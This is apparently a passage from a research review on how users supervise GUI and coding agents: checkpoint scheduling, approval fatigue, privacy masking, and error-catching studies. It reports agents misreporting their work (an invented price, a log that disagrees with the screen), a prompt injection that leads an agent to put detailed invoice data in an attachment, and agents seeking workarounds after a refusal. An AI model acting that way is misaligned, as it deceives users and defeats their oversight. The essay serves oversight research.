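In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should stop during a long task so that the user loses as little time as possible. They first watched eight people check the work of three existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but they didn't want to check every step either. One said that if they had to do that, "I'd rather do it myself."

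Most participants worked in a cycle that began with checking whether the final screenshot matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, corrected the agent at the first wrong step, and waited while it redid the rest. The most common fault was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and the screen. In one case, the list of actions included a click on July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9 selected, which someone reading only the text would have missed.

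The researchers turned this cycle into a scheduling model. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first mistake could occur.

- C is the time the user needs to confirm the state after step j.
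- P is the probability that the agent got every step since i right.
- F(m) is the probability that it made its first mistake at step m.
- D(m) is the time the user needs to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m.
- R(m) is the time needed to correct step m and redo everything from m to j.
- V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish the task once the user has confirmed step k.

There is always a check at the end, so a program starts there and works backward, finding the best place for the next check after each step. In a simulated 16-step task, the agent got steps 6 to 9 right 75% of the time and the others at least 90% of the time, and the program placed more of its checks around steps 6 to 9. When the agent's accuracy on each step was 70% or lower, the program put a check after nearly every step, and when it was 99%, the program kept only the final check.

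Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, an agent would finish each task without a mistake only about a third of the time. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks. Participants had to confirm more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to think about the most recent steps.

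Most of the time saved came from trials with a mistake early in the task, where the checks cut total time by about 29%. When the mistake came late, the checks added 4.5%. Six of the seven trials each person completed contained a mistake, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent. Participants had no other work to do, so the results don't include the effect of interrupting it.

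The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. That assumption doesn't hold for the reply to Dana, because a check after the agent sends it comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could make checks mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. An agent could follow the schedule for checks on its progress and still ask every time before it presses Send.

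### Agents that ask for help they don't need

*Mobile-Aptus* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "over-soliciting" for an agent that asks for help with steps it could have done correctly alone. The researchers' phone agent gives each action it plans a confidence score from 1 to 5, and asks for help when the score is at or below a threshold the user sets. They first trained the agent to produce these scores using annotated examples. They then trained it further on cases where a wrong score had led it to ask unnecessarily or to go ahead when it needed help, along with similar cases.

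OS-Kairos, an earlier agent, also relies on confidence scores. On recorded tasks, 70.75% of its requests were necessary, compared with 84.83% of the new agent's. The new agent also made fewer requests, averaging 1.06 per task instead of 1.59. These figures imply that unnecessary requests fell from about 0.47 to 0.16 per task, but necessary ones also fell, from about 1.12 to 0.90. The new agent therefore interrupted people less partly because it missed more of the moments when it needed their help.

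The same tradeoff appeared in a test of 50 tasks on real phones. Mobile-Aptus asked for help 32 times and completed 31 tasks, while OS-Kairos asked 48 times and completed 35. Some users might accept four fewer completed tasks in return for 16 fewer interruptions, though 50 tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. In these tests, the person also had to supply the correct action, which is more work than approving one.

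Both agents asked far more often on a set of tasks they weren't trained on, with Mobile-Aptus asking 5.18 times per task and OS-Kairos 6.42. This is a drawback of showing the full screen whenever an app is unfamiliar, because the user could see five full screens in a single task.

### Few large requests or many small ones

Most people would probably accept a full-screen request that takes over their phone once, before the agent buys a €400 flight. Ten of them in an afternoon, for changes to a calendar, would be hard to put up with. Smaller displays help, but the user still has to stop what they are doing and pick it up again afterwards:

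total time = number of requests × (switching time + viewing time)

An agent can sometimes save the user more time by asking for approval less often than by showing less of the screen. As an invented example, suppose that switching to a request takes 20 seconds, checking a region takes 5 and checking a full screen takes 15. Ten requests then take 250 seconds with regions and 350 with full screens. If the agent can instead collect the ten decisions on two full screens that take 30 seconds each to check, the total is 100 seconds, including switching.

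When Zhou and colleagues made each confirmation take longer in the scheduling model, the best schedule spread the checks farther apart. A designer who replaces regions with full screens should therefore keep the request before a payment but cut back on optional checks, and accept that the agent may do more work before anyone notices a mistake.

Jin and colleagues point out that grouping requests reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent decision. They argue that the timing and prominence of a request should depend on the consequences of waiting and on what the user is doing. An agent has good reason to make the phone buzz if a hotel is holding a room for ten minutes, but a question about which profile photo to use can wait until the user next looks.

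These ideas are part of Calm Agent, a proposal for agents that run for minutes or hours but get only a few seconds of a user's attention at a time. Users who return to a task should be able to describe a new or revised goal in words, use an existing control such as a pause button, or check how the task is going.

Jin and colleagues report no user study of the proposal or of Orvlet, the prototype that illustrates it. It is therefore unclear whether people would get more of their own work done with Orvlet, or how often they would overlook a question shown unobtrusively at the edge of the screen.

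### Approving out of habit

Browser makers had to deal with repeated warnings long before GUI agents existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser warned of malware or phishing, users continued to the site 9% to 23% of the time, depending on the browser and the type of warning. They continued more often when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, 33% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

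The researchers found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. Repetition may partly explain the gap between the browsers, since Chrome repeated its identity warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered the user's decision by default. But getting past the warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, so repetition may not be the whole explanation.

False alarms probably matter too. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, whereas an identity warning often meant only that a harmless site had a technical fault. Some users paid attention before continuing, since a fifth of the Firefox users who clicked through an identity warning first changed an option the browser had selected by default.

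These percentages don't transfer directly to agents. Browser warnings are exceptional and designed to discourage people from continuing, whereas approval requests are a normal part of an agent's work and the right answer is usually yes. People will therefore probably approve far more often and form the habit faster. But users know what they asked the agent to do, so a wrong name or amount should be easier to judge than an obscure technical error. The effects of repetition and false alarms seem more likely to carry over than the percentages.

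Coding agents, which ask before they run commands, provide more direct evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading. In a controlled study, however, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

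The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Browser studies have had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory experiment in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those with shorter sessions. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, because it was replacing most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even with these reservations, the fall from 17% to 5% is a reason to be wary of asking users about every tap.

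Fewer refusals can also mean that people have learned to trust an agent that does good work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations among people who review code written by agents. It found that reviewers approved more code over time and wrote 28% fewer comments on it. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. It argues that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But it can't rule out that some of the reduction was reasonable, since work that rarely needs fixing may need less review.

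Some people stop reading approval requests because there is little in them to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in released products show a raw command on one line. Others turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

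More detailed requests may hold people's attention better. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people may have more opinions about a plan, so the gap doesn't prove that extra detail makes them more careful.

In the earlier comparison of a region with the full screen, the user's chance of catching a mistake was fixed. If that chance falls with every request, showing a needless full screen in the morning makes the user less likely to catch a mistake on the one shown before an expensive purchase that afternoon. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may also reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Agents should therefore treat ten quick taps on Approve as weak evidence that the user wants them to stop asking.

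### Who else can see the screenshot

Suppose the agent sends a full screenshot of the messaging app to the owner's lock screen while the phone is face up on a table in a meeting. A colleague in the next seat can read the draft to Dana and previews of messages from the owner's doctor and sister, who have no say in whether their messages are shown. The same could happen on a shared family tablet or a laptop connected to a projector.

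A crop of the conversation with Dana leaves out the other previews, but it still shows what she wrote. Even a text request reveals that the owner can't make Thursday. On a lock screen, it's safer to show only that the agent is waiting and display the picture after the owner unlocks the phone. This adds a step to each request, which is another reason to send fewer of them. The agent can also vary what it sends by where it will appear, showing a full screenshot on the owner's unlocked phone and a short notice on the shared tablet.

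Cropping the screenshot shown to the user doesn't hide anything from the AI model that operates the app. If that model runs on a company's servers, it may already have received the whole screen, including any previews, to choose its next tap.

### Hiding private details from a remote model

*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that controls what a remote model may see, element by element. An agent asked to send a beach photo to Bob needs to find that photo and Bob's conversation, but the screens along the way also show family pictures and messages from other people.

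CAPED first lists the apps the task needs, the items to look for in them, and the types of those items. For each screenshot, it then applies a default based on the type of screen. It leaves settings pages visible, hides images but not text in galleries, and hides both in message lists. Finally, it restores the elements that the task needs. For example, it can use a local vision model to check whether a particular thumbnail shows a beach. It covers the remaining private elements with solid blocks and replaces names with placeholders. CAPED is designed to do all this on the phone, before any screenshot leaves it, although the prototype ran on other computers.

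To measure how well this works, Shen and colleagues planted private facts in the apps for 28 tasks. An AI judge looked through all the screenshots from each task and identified which unrelated facts it could infer from them. Health, financial and legal facts counted up to three times as much as minor ones. A leakage score of 1 means everything leaked. The researchers averaged the scores over fully completed tasks only, so a method got no credit for hiding so much that the agent failed.

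| Protection | Leakage score | Tasks fully completed, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 24 |
| Replacing private text only | 0.752 | 24 |
| CAPED without the list of what the task needs | 0.028 | 9 |
| CAPED without restoring individual elements | 0.124 | 21 |
| Full CAPED | 0.268 | 25 |

Replacing text alone barely helped, because photos, faces and product recommendations revealed much of the same information. The full system helped much more overall, but in Gmail, Drive and Photos the score fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. The agent also did worse at ordinary work with the system on, completing 64 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks instead of 77.

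In *Anonymization-Enhanced Privacy Protection for Mobile GUI Agents*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent use private values without seeing them. Their software replaces a phone number, for example, with a label like "PHONE_NUMBER#a1b2c" and keeps a table of the real values on a trusted device. When the agent types the label, the software enters the real number. If the task requires comparing private values, such as finding which of two dates is earlier, a small local model can compare them and give the agent only the answer.

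In tests on screenshots containing invented personal details, the method cut the leakage rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 97.14% to 18.84%, while accuracy on ordinary questions about the screens fell from 93% to 90%. A smaller model, UI-TARS-7B, leaked about as little with the labels, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 61%.

### When masking hides what the user has to check

Both systems protect private data from a remote model. The same software could cover the doctor's message before a screenshot goes to a shared tablet, but neither team tested using it to prepare images for the user. A screenshot that shows enough for an agent to carry out its task may not show enough for the user to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task.

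In one CAPED test, the software covered the thumbnails the agent needed to identify a receipt in a photo album. A user asked to approve the agent's choice from the same masked image would not have been able to identify the receipt either.

Masking can also do harm even when the agent can act without trouble. Suppose the agent picks a photo of a beach to send to Bob, and the software hides the photos around it as irrelevant. The user can't see that the next photo is the one they meant. Likewise, if the agent picks one of two Danas in a contact list, hiding all the other names would hide the second Dana. The software judges relevance from the same instruction the agent is following, so it may hide the information that would reveal a misunderstanding.

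Placeholders create a more technical problem. A label such as "FIRST_NAME#0t3ia" means nothing to a person who wants to check a recipient. Worse, the same label can stand for two different values. Software that reads text from screenshots makes occasional errors, so Zhao and colleagues treat a piece of text as a known value if the two are more than 85% similar:

similarity = 1 − number of changed characters ÷ length of the longer text

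Two eight-digit phone numbers that differ in one digit have a similarity of 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, so they could get the same label. A shared label is helpful if the software has misread a digit, but in an approval request it could hide that the agent is about to text a stranger.

In screenshots meant for the user, a developer could have the software never mask the facts the user has to check, such as the recipient, the account, the amount or a warning. The software can cover other people's messages and label what it has hidden, for example "4 other conversations hidden". If two contacts are named Dana, the request can say so without showing either conversation. The user should also be able to remove the masks after unlocking the device.

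CAPED has a similar way to recover from excessive masking. When the agent tries to tap a covered area, the software can ask the user whether to reveal that area to the remote model for that one action. This happened only a few times in the tests, and the software approved the requests automatically, so Shen and colleagues couldn't tell how real users would respond. Users would also have one more request to answer, and they would need to see what is under the mask to answer it sensibly.

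## Whether more context helps people catch errors

The comparison of crops and full screens depended on how likely the user is to catch a mistake. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly by counting how many errors people find in an agent's work. Extra context has helped in some studies, but in others it mainly made people more confident in wrong judgments.

### When the agent's log and the screen disagree

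Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list a cooking site's tuna appetizers in a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants had the full display, including the text log and live browser.

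Even so, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipe list and 10 of 12 at the aquarium calculation. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which recorded that the agent had added three items, but a glance at the cart in the browser would have shown only two.

A picture of the final screen would have been less useful for the aquarium task. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. A crop of the calculation would have shown correct arithmetic based on an invented price, so the agent also needed to label the price as an estimate.

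Some participants noticed a warning sign and carried on anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust the result.

Participants in the ReUseIt study, who reviewed recordings of web agents, wanted to see proof that an agent had done what it claimed. Liu and colleagues suggest a design, which they didn't test, that would link each of the agent's statements to the time of the action and outline the relevant element on the screen. The software would flag any mismatch between the statement and the screen. For the pizza order, it could compare "three items" with the number of items in the cart.

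An automatic comparison would also make mistakes. In the ReUseIt evaluation, GPT-4o judged whether each run had succeeded, based on the task, the agent's answer and the last three screenshots. A person then checked 45 of these verdicts and judged about 15% of the runs GPT-4o had passed to be failures. A newer model would probably do better, but a label such as "Matches the screen" would still sometimes be wrong, and it might discourage users from checking for themselves.

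### Why people accept a wrong answer

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to judge answers the agent had already produced. The researchers compared three ways to summarize the agent's work. In each, clicking on part of the summary brought up screenshots with the relevant information highlighted.

| Summary | What it contained | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per task |
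|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | A short account of the answer and process, with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each summary came with its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants also spent the most time on the specification, which may have helped them find more errors.

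Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." In the aquarium example, a reasonable process would be to open the official website, find the prices, multiply the daily price by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. That process would look just as sensible if the agent invented one of the prices. A reviewer who approves of the method still has to check that the agent carried out each step, and a flowchart makes that check easy to skip because a failed step can look much like a successful one.

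Visible evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because there was "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." Such evidence reassures reviewers only about the criteria they remember. Someone who checks the price, date and number of tickets may not notice that the agent never checked whether the family qualifies for a residents' discount. Some participants also overlooked available evidence, for example by opening only one of several screenshots attached to a claim.

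Another participant complained that citations confine the reviewer to the agent's path: "We can only validate by the path they go through." If the agent takes the aquarium's ticket price from an outdated travel blog, the reviewer can follow the citation to confirm that the agent copied the price correctly, but the citation doesn't lead to the aquarium's current price list. A crop that the agent chooses has the same weakness, as with the picture of the sparkling water that left out the other flavors.

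The specification partly solved this problem. Its list of assumptions showed choices the agent could have made differently, such as whether a museum membership should cover guests. One participant also valued being told what the agent had failed to find. But others found it hard to judge requirements separately from the actions behind them. Participants consulted the full log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations.

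People don't necessarily prefer the display they consider best for checking. On average, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI interface first for checking answers but last for overall preference. This is another reason not to treat the preference for AgentLens as evidence that its users would catch more mistakes.

### Faster checks and false confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the Magentic-UI log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web, and the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than five minutes on each answer.

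The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g:

g = small-sample correction × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives an effect size (g) of −0.65. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no improvement in speed. Across all answers, the new interface saved only 12 seconds on average.

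Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old interface to 77.1% with the new one, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The researchers don't consider this gain (g = 0.18) meaningful. The published averages imply that the new interface didn't help participants catch more errors, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgments were on right answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of these with the old interface and none with the new one.

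The new interface did make participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence in those answers was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface. The difference was large (g = 0.85), but with only 11 missed errors in each condition, the confidence interval for g extends from about zero to 1.88.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence. They had written the checklists by hand to reflect the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and overlooked errors elsewhere. A reviewer who confirms that 4 × €30 is €120 may feel that they have checked the answer, even if the €30 is wrong.

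Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people using a coding agent. Each participant completed six programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a defect that the study's automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and change the code. They still left 43 of the 71 defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

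Participants were almost as confident about code whose defects they had missed as about code they had fixed. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code rather than checking it more carefully.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. In the second half, participants resolved 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28% in the first, but their confidence barely changed. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups were small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the result suggests that a caught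 mistake may not keep users alert for long.

### Monitoring an agent during other work

Sidekick is one of the few systems for GUI agents that have reduced the number of errors left in the work. Chang and colleagues had 30 people solve arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. They instructed the agent to plant two random errors in each of three 16-entry columns. Participants earned one point for each arithmetic problem and three for each correct spreadsheet entry, but lost 12 for each wrong one, so they had a reason to check the spreadsheet.

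Participants worked in eight-minute sessions under four conditions:

- Manual: They did both tasks without an agent.
- Chat: The agent reported its progress in an ordinary chat window.
- Peripheral text: A small floating display also summarized what the agent was doing.
- Sidekick: The floating display added a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colored status signal. Participants also got a spoken summary with a visual replay when they returned to the agent, and narration and highlights while they watched it work.

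An average of 2.51 errors remained with chat, 2.32 with peripheral text and 1.31 with Sidekick. Sidekick's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. Participants didn't spend significantly more time monitoring the agent with Sidekick. Each time they switched to the agent, they stayed for an average of 12.8 seconds with chat, 10.5 with peripheral text and 8.6 with Sidekick. They switched about equally often and reported similar levels of trust in all three conditions.

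The benefit was less clear for the two tasks combined. Participants averaged 162.6 points with Sidekick and 148.3 with chat, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Some participants found Sidekick's many signals distracting.

The study can't isolate the effect of seeing the agent's screen, because the thumbnails came with colors, speech and replay. The colors showed people when to look as well as what had happened. An AI model compared screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether the action had worked. The display turned yellow after more than three consecutive failures, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, when Sidekick paused the agent.

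In their comments, 21 participants called the color cues useful and 12 mentioned the thumbnails. But the two planted errors in a column wouldn't necessarily have triggered a color change, so participants may have found some of them in other ways. One participant used the replay to see which cells the agent had just edited.

The peripheral text display also had a color, but it never changed. One participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". A small crop in an approval request could give the same impression if users assume that no warning means the agent found no problems, when it may not have checked for any.

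### Narrowed attention

People can miss parts of the page even when they watch the agent work on a full screen. Tang and colleagues tested 22 participants on websites with dark patterns. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and oversaw recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Participants could pause the video or skip the task, and letting the video continue counted as approval.

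People avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. For example, 80% of those supervising the agent avoided the pre-ticked box, compared with 33% of those working alone. Avoidance rates were the same for four patterns and lower with the agent for two. The researchers report an improvement in 14 of the 16, but their published rates support this only if the four ties count as improvements.

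But participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. They often avoided a dark pattern by stopping when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This can prevent harm even if the user doesn't know exactly what is wrong. However, every website in the study contained a dark pattern, so the study couldn't measure how often such caution would interrupt harmless tasks.

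Several participants looked only at what the agent had chosen, which the researchers call "attentional tunneling". The interface may have made this worse by placing the agent's written plan beside the page. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, which took attention away from the page. A short reason next to the selected product, such as "cheapest of the 12 results", would save the user from guessing and give them a specific claim to check.

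Participants almost always examined the agent's work when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This is encouraging for approval requests, as long as there aren't so many that approving becomes a habit.

The evidence for narrowed attention in this study comes mainly from participants' own accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements with smart glasses, but the patterns didn't differ reliably between defects that people resolved and those they missed. Participants who missed one defect and resolved another tended to fix their gaze on more points per minute when they resolved it, but across all participants the rate was lower for resolved defects. The researchers analyzed general patterns, such as the number and size of eye movements. Recording which parts of the screen people look at would better show whether a full screen widens their attention.

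### Approving a single action

Sidekick tested monitoring, and the Microsoft studies tested judgments of finished work. *HANSEL* (2026), a system for checking web agents, also asked people to accept or correct finished answers. A wrong answer, such as an aquarium calculation, can still be corrected after someone reads it. An approval request is different because the user has to decide about one action before it happens, and some actions, such as a payment, may be final.

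Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of decision directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four ways of presenting an approval request. Each participant decided whether to approve each of 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note in a document leads the agent to put the detailed invoice data in report.csv, and the agent then asks to send the file. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless. A screenshot of the finished email would look fine too, because the evidence of the problem is in the user's first instruction and an earlier step.

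| Information in the request | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, original instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

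The last version quoted the original instruction, showed the exact action and added a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It highlighted the steps behind that statement, which participants could open to check. It didn't label the action as a violation, so participants still had to compare the action with the instruction.

The fall from 55.0% to 32.5% suggests that additional facts helped people refuse unsafe actions. The final version contained the same facts as the full log, so the further fall to 24.2% would be due to how those facts were organized. But this further fall is uncertain. After adjusting for factors such as the type and length of the task, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

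Here, participants' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat more closely with the organized version than with the full log, so better-organized evidence didn't appear to produce the false confidence found in the third Microsoft study. The results may differ because the organized version drew on a record of what the agent had done, while the Microsoft checklists followed the agent's own account. But the tasks and participants also differed.

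People took longer with the organized version and wrongly refused more safe actions. The method used earlier to compare a crop with the full screen gives a rough estimate of when the organized version is worth showing. If 5% of requests are unsafe, it prevents 0.05 × (0.550 − 0.242) = 0.0154 more unsafe approvals per request than the short description, but takes 16.9 seconds longer. It is worth showing when an unsafe approval would do more harm than losing about 1,100 seconds of the user's time, or €6 at €20 an hour. If each wrongly refused action also wastes a minute, the threshold rises to about 1,300 seconds. These figures use median times and error rates from an experiment where half of the actions were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request may be less alert.

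The organized version didn't help with every kind of mistake. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the full log and the same number with the organized version. One sentence may not be enough to explain how information passed from a private document into a spreadsheet, then into a summary and then into an email.

The study also gave participants correct statements of the consequences, which a working system would have to produce itself. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it missed a violation, the user could see an accurate description of the email but not learn where the attachment's contents came from.

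Catching an unsafe action also helps only if the user's refusal stops the agent from getting the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are often designed to look for an alternative after a refusal. If the user refuses to send report.csv, the agent might paste its contents into the email. A request that lets the user give a reason, such as "The auditor should get totals only", would make it clearer that the user objects to sharing the data, not just to attaching the file.

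The results from Hossain and colleagues support showing the exact details and relevant history. But the study used text and event logs instead of screenshots, so it doesn't establish whether those details should appear in a crop, a full screen or a generated panel. None of the user studies described here directly compared how many errors people catch with a crop and with the full screen.

To compare the crop with the full screen directly, researchers would need to show people the same proposed actions with each display and include errors both inside and outside the crop. The crop would have an unfair advantage if every error were inside it, because it would remove only distractions, and people using it alone couldn't see any of the errors if they were all outside. Researchers would also have to include many correct actions, since people would catch every error if a display led them to refuse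 everything. To reflect how people use an agent that works in the background, researchers could interrupt participants during another task and record how long they took to decide and return to it.
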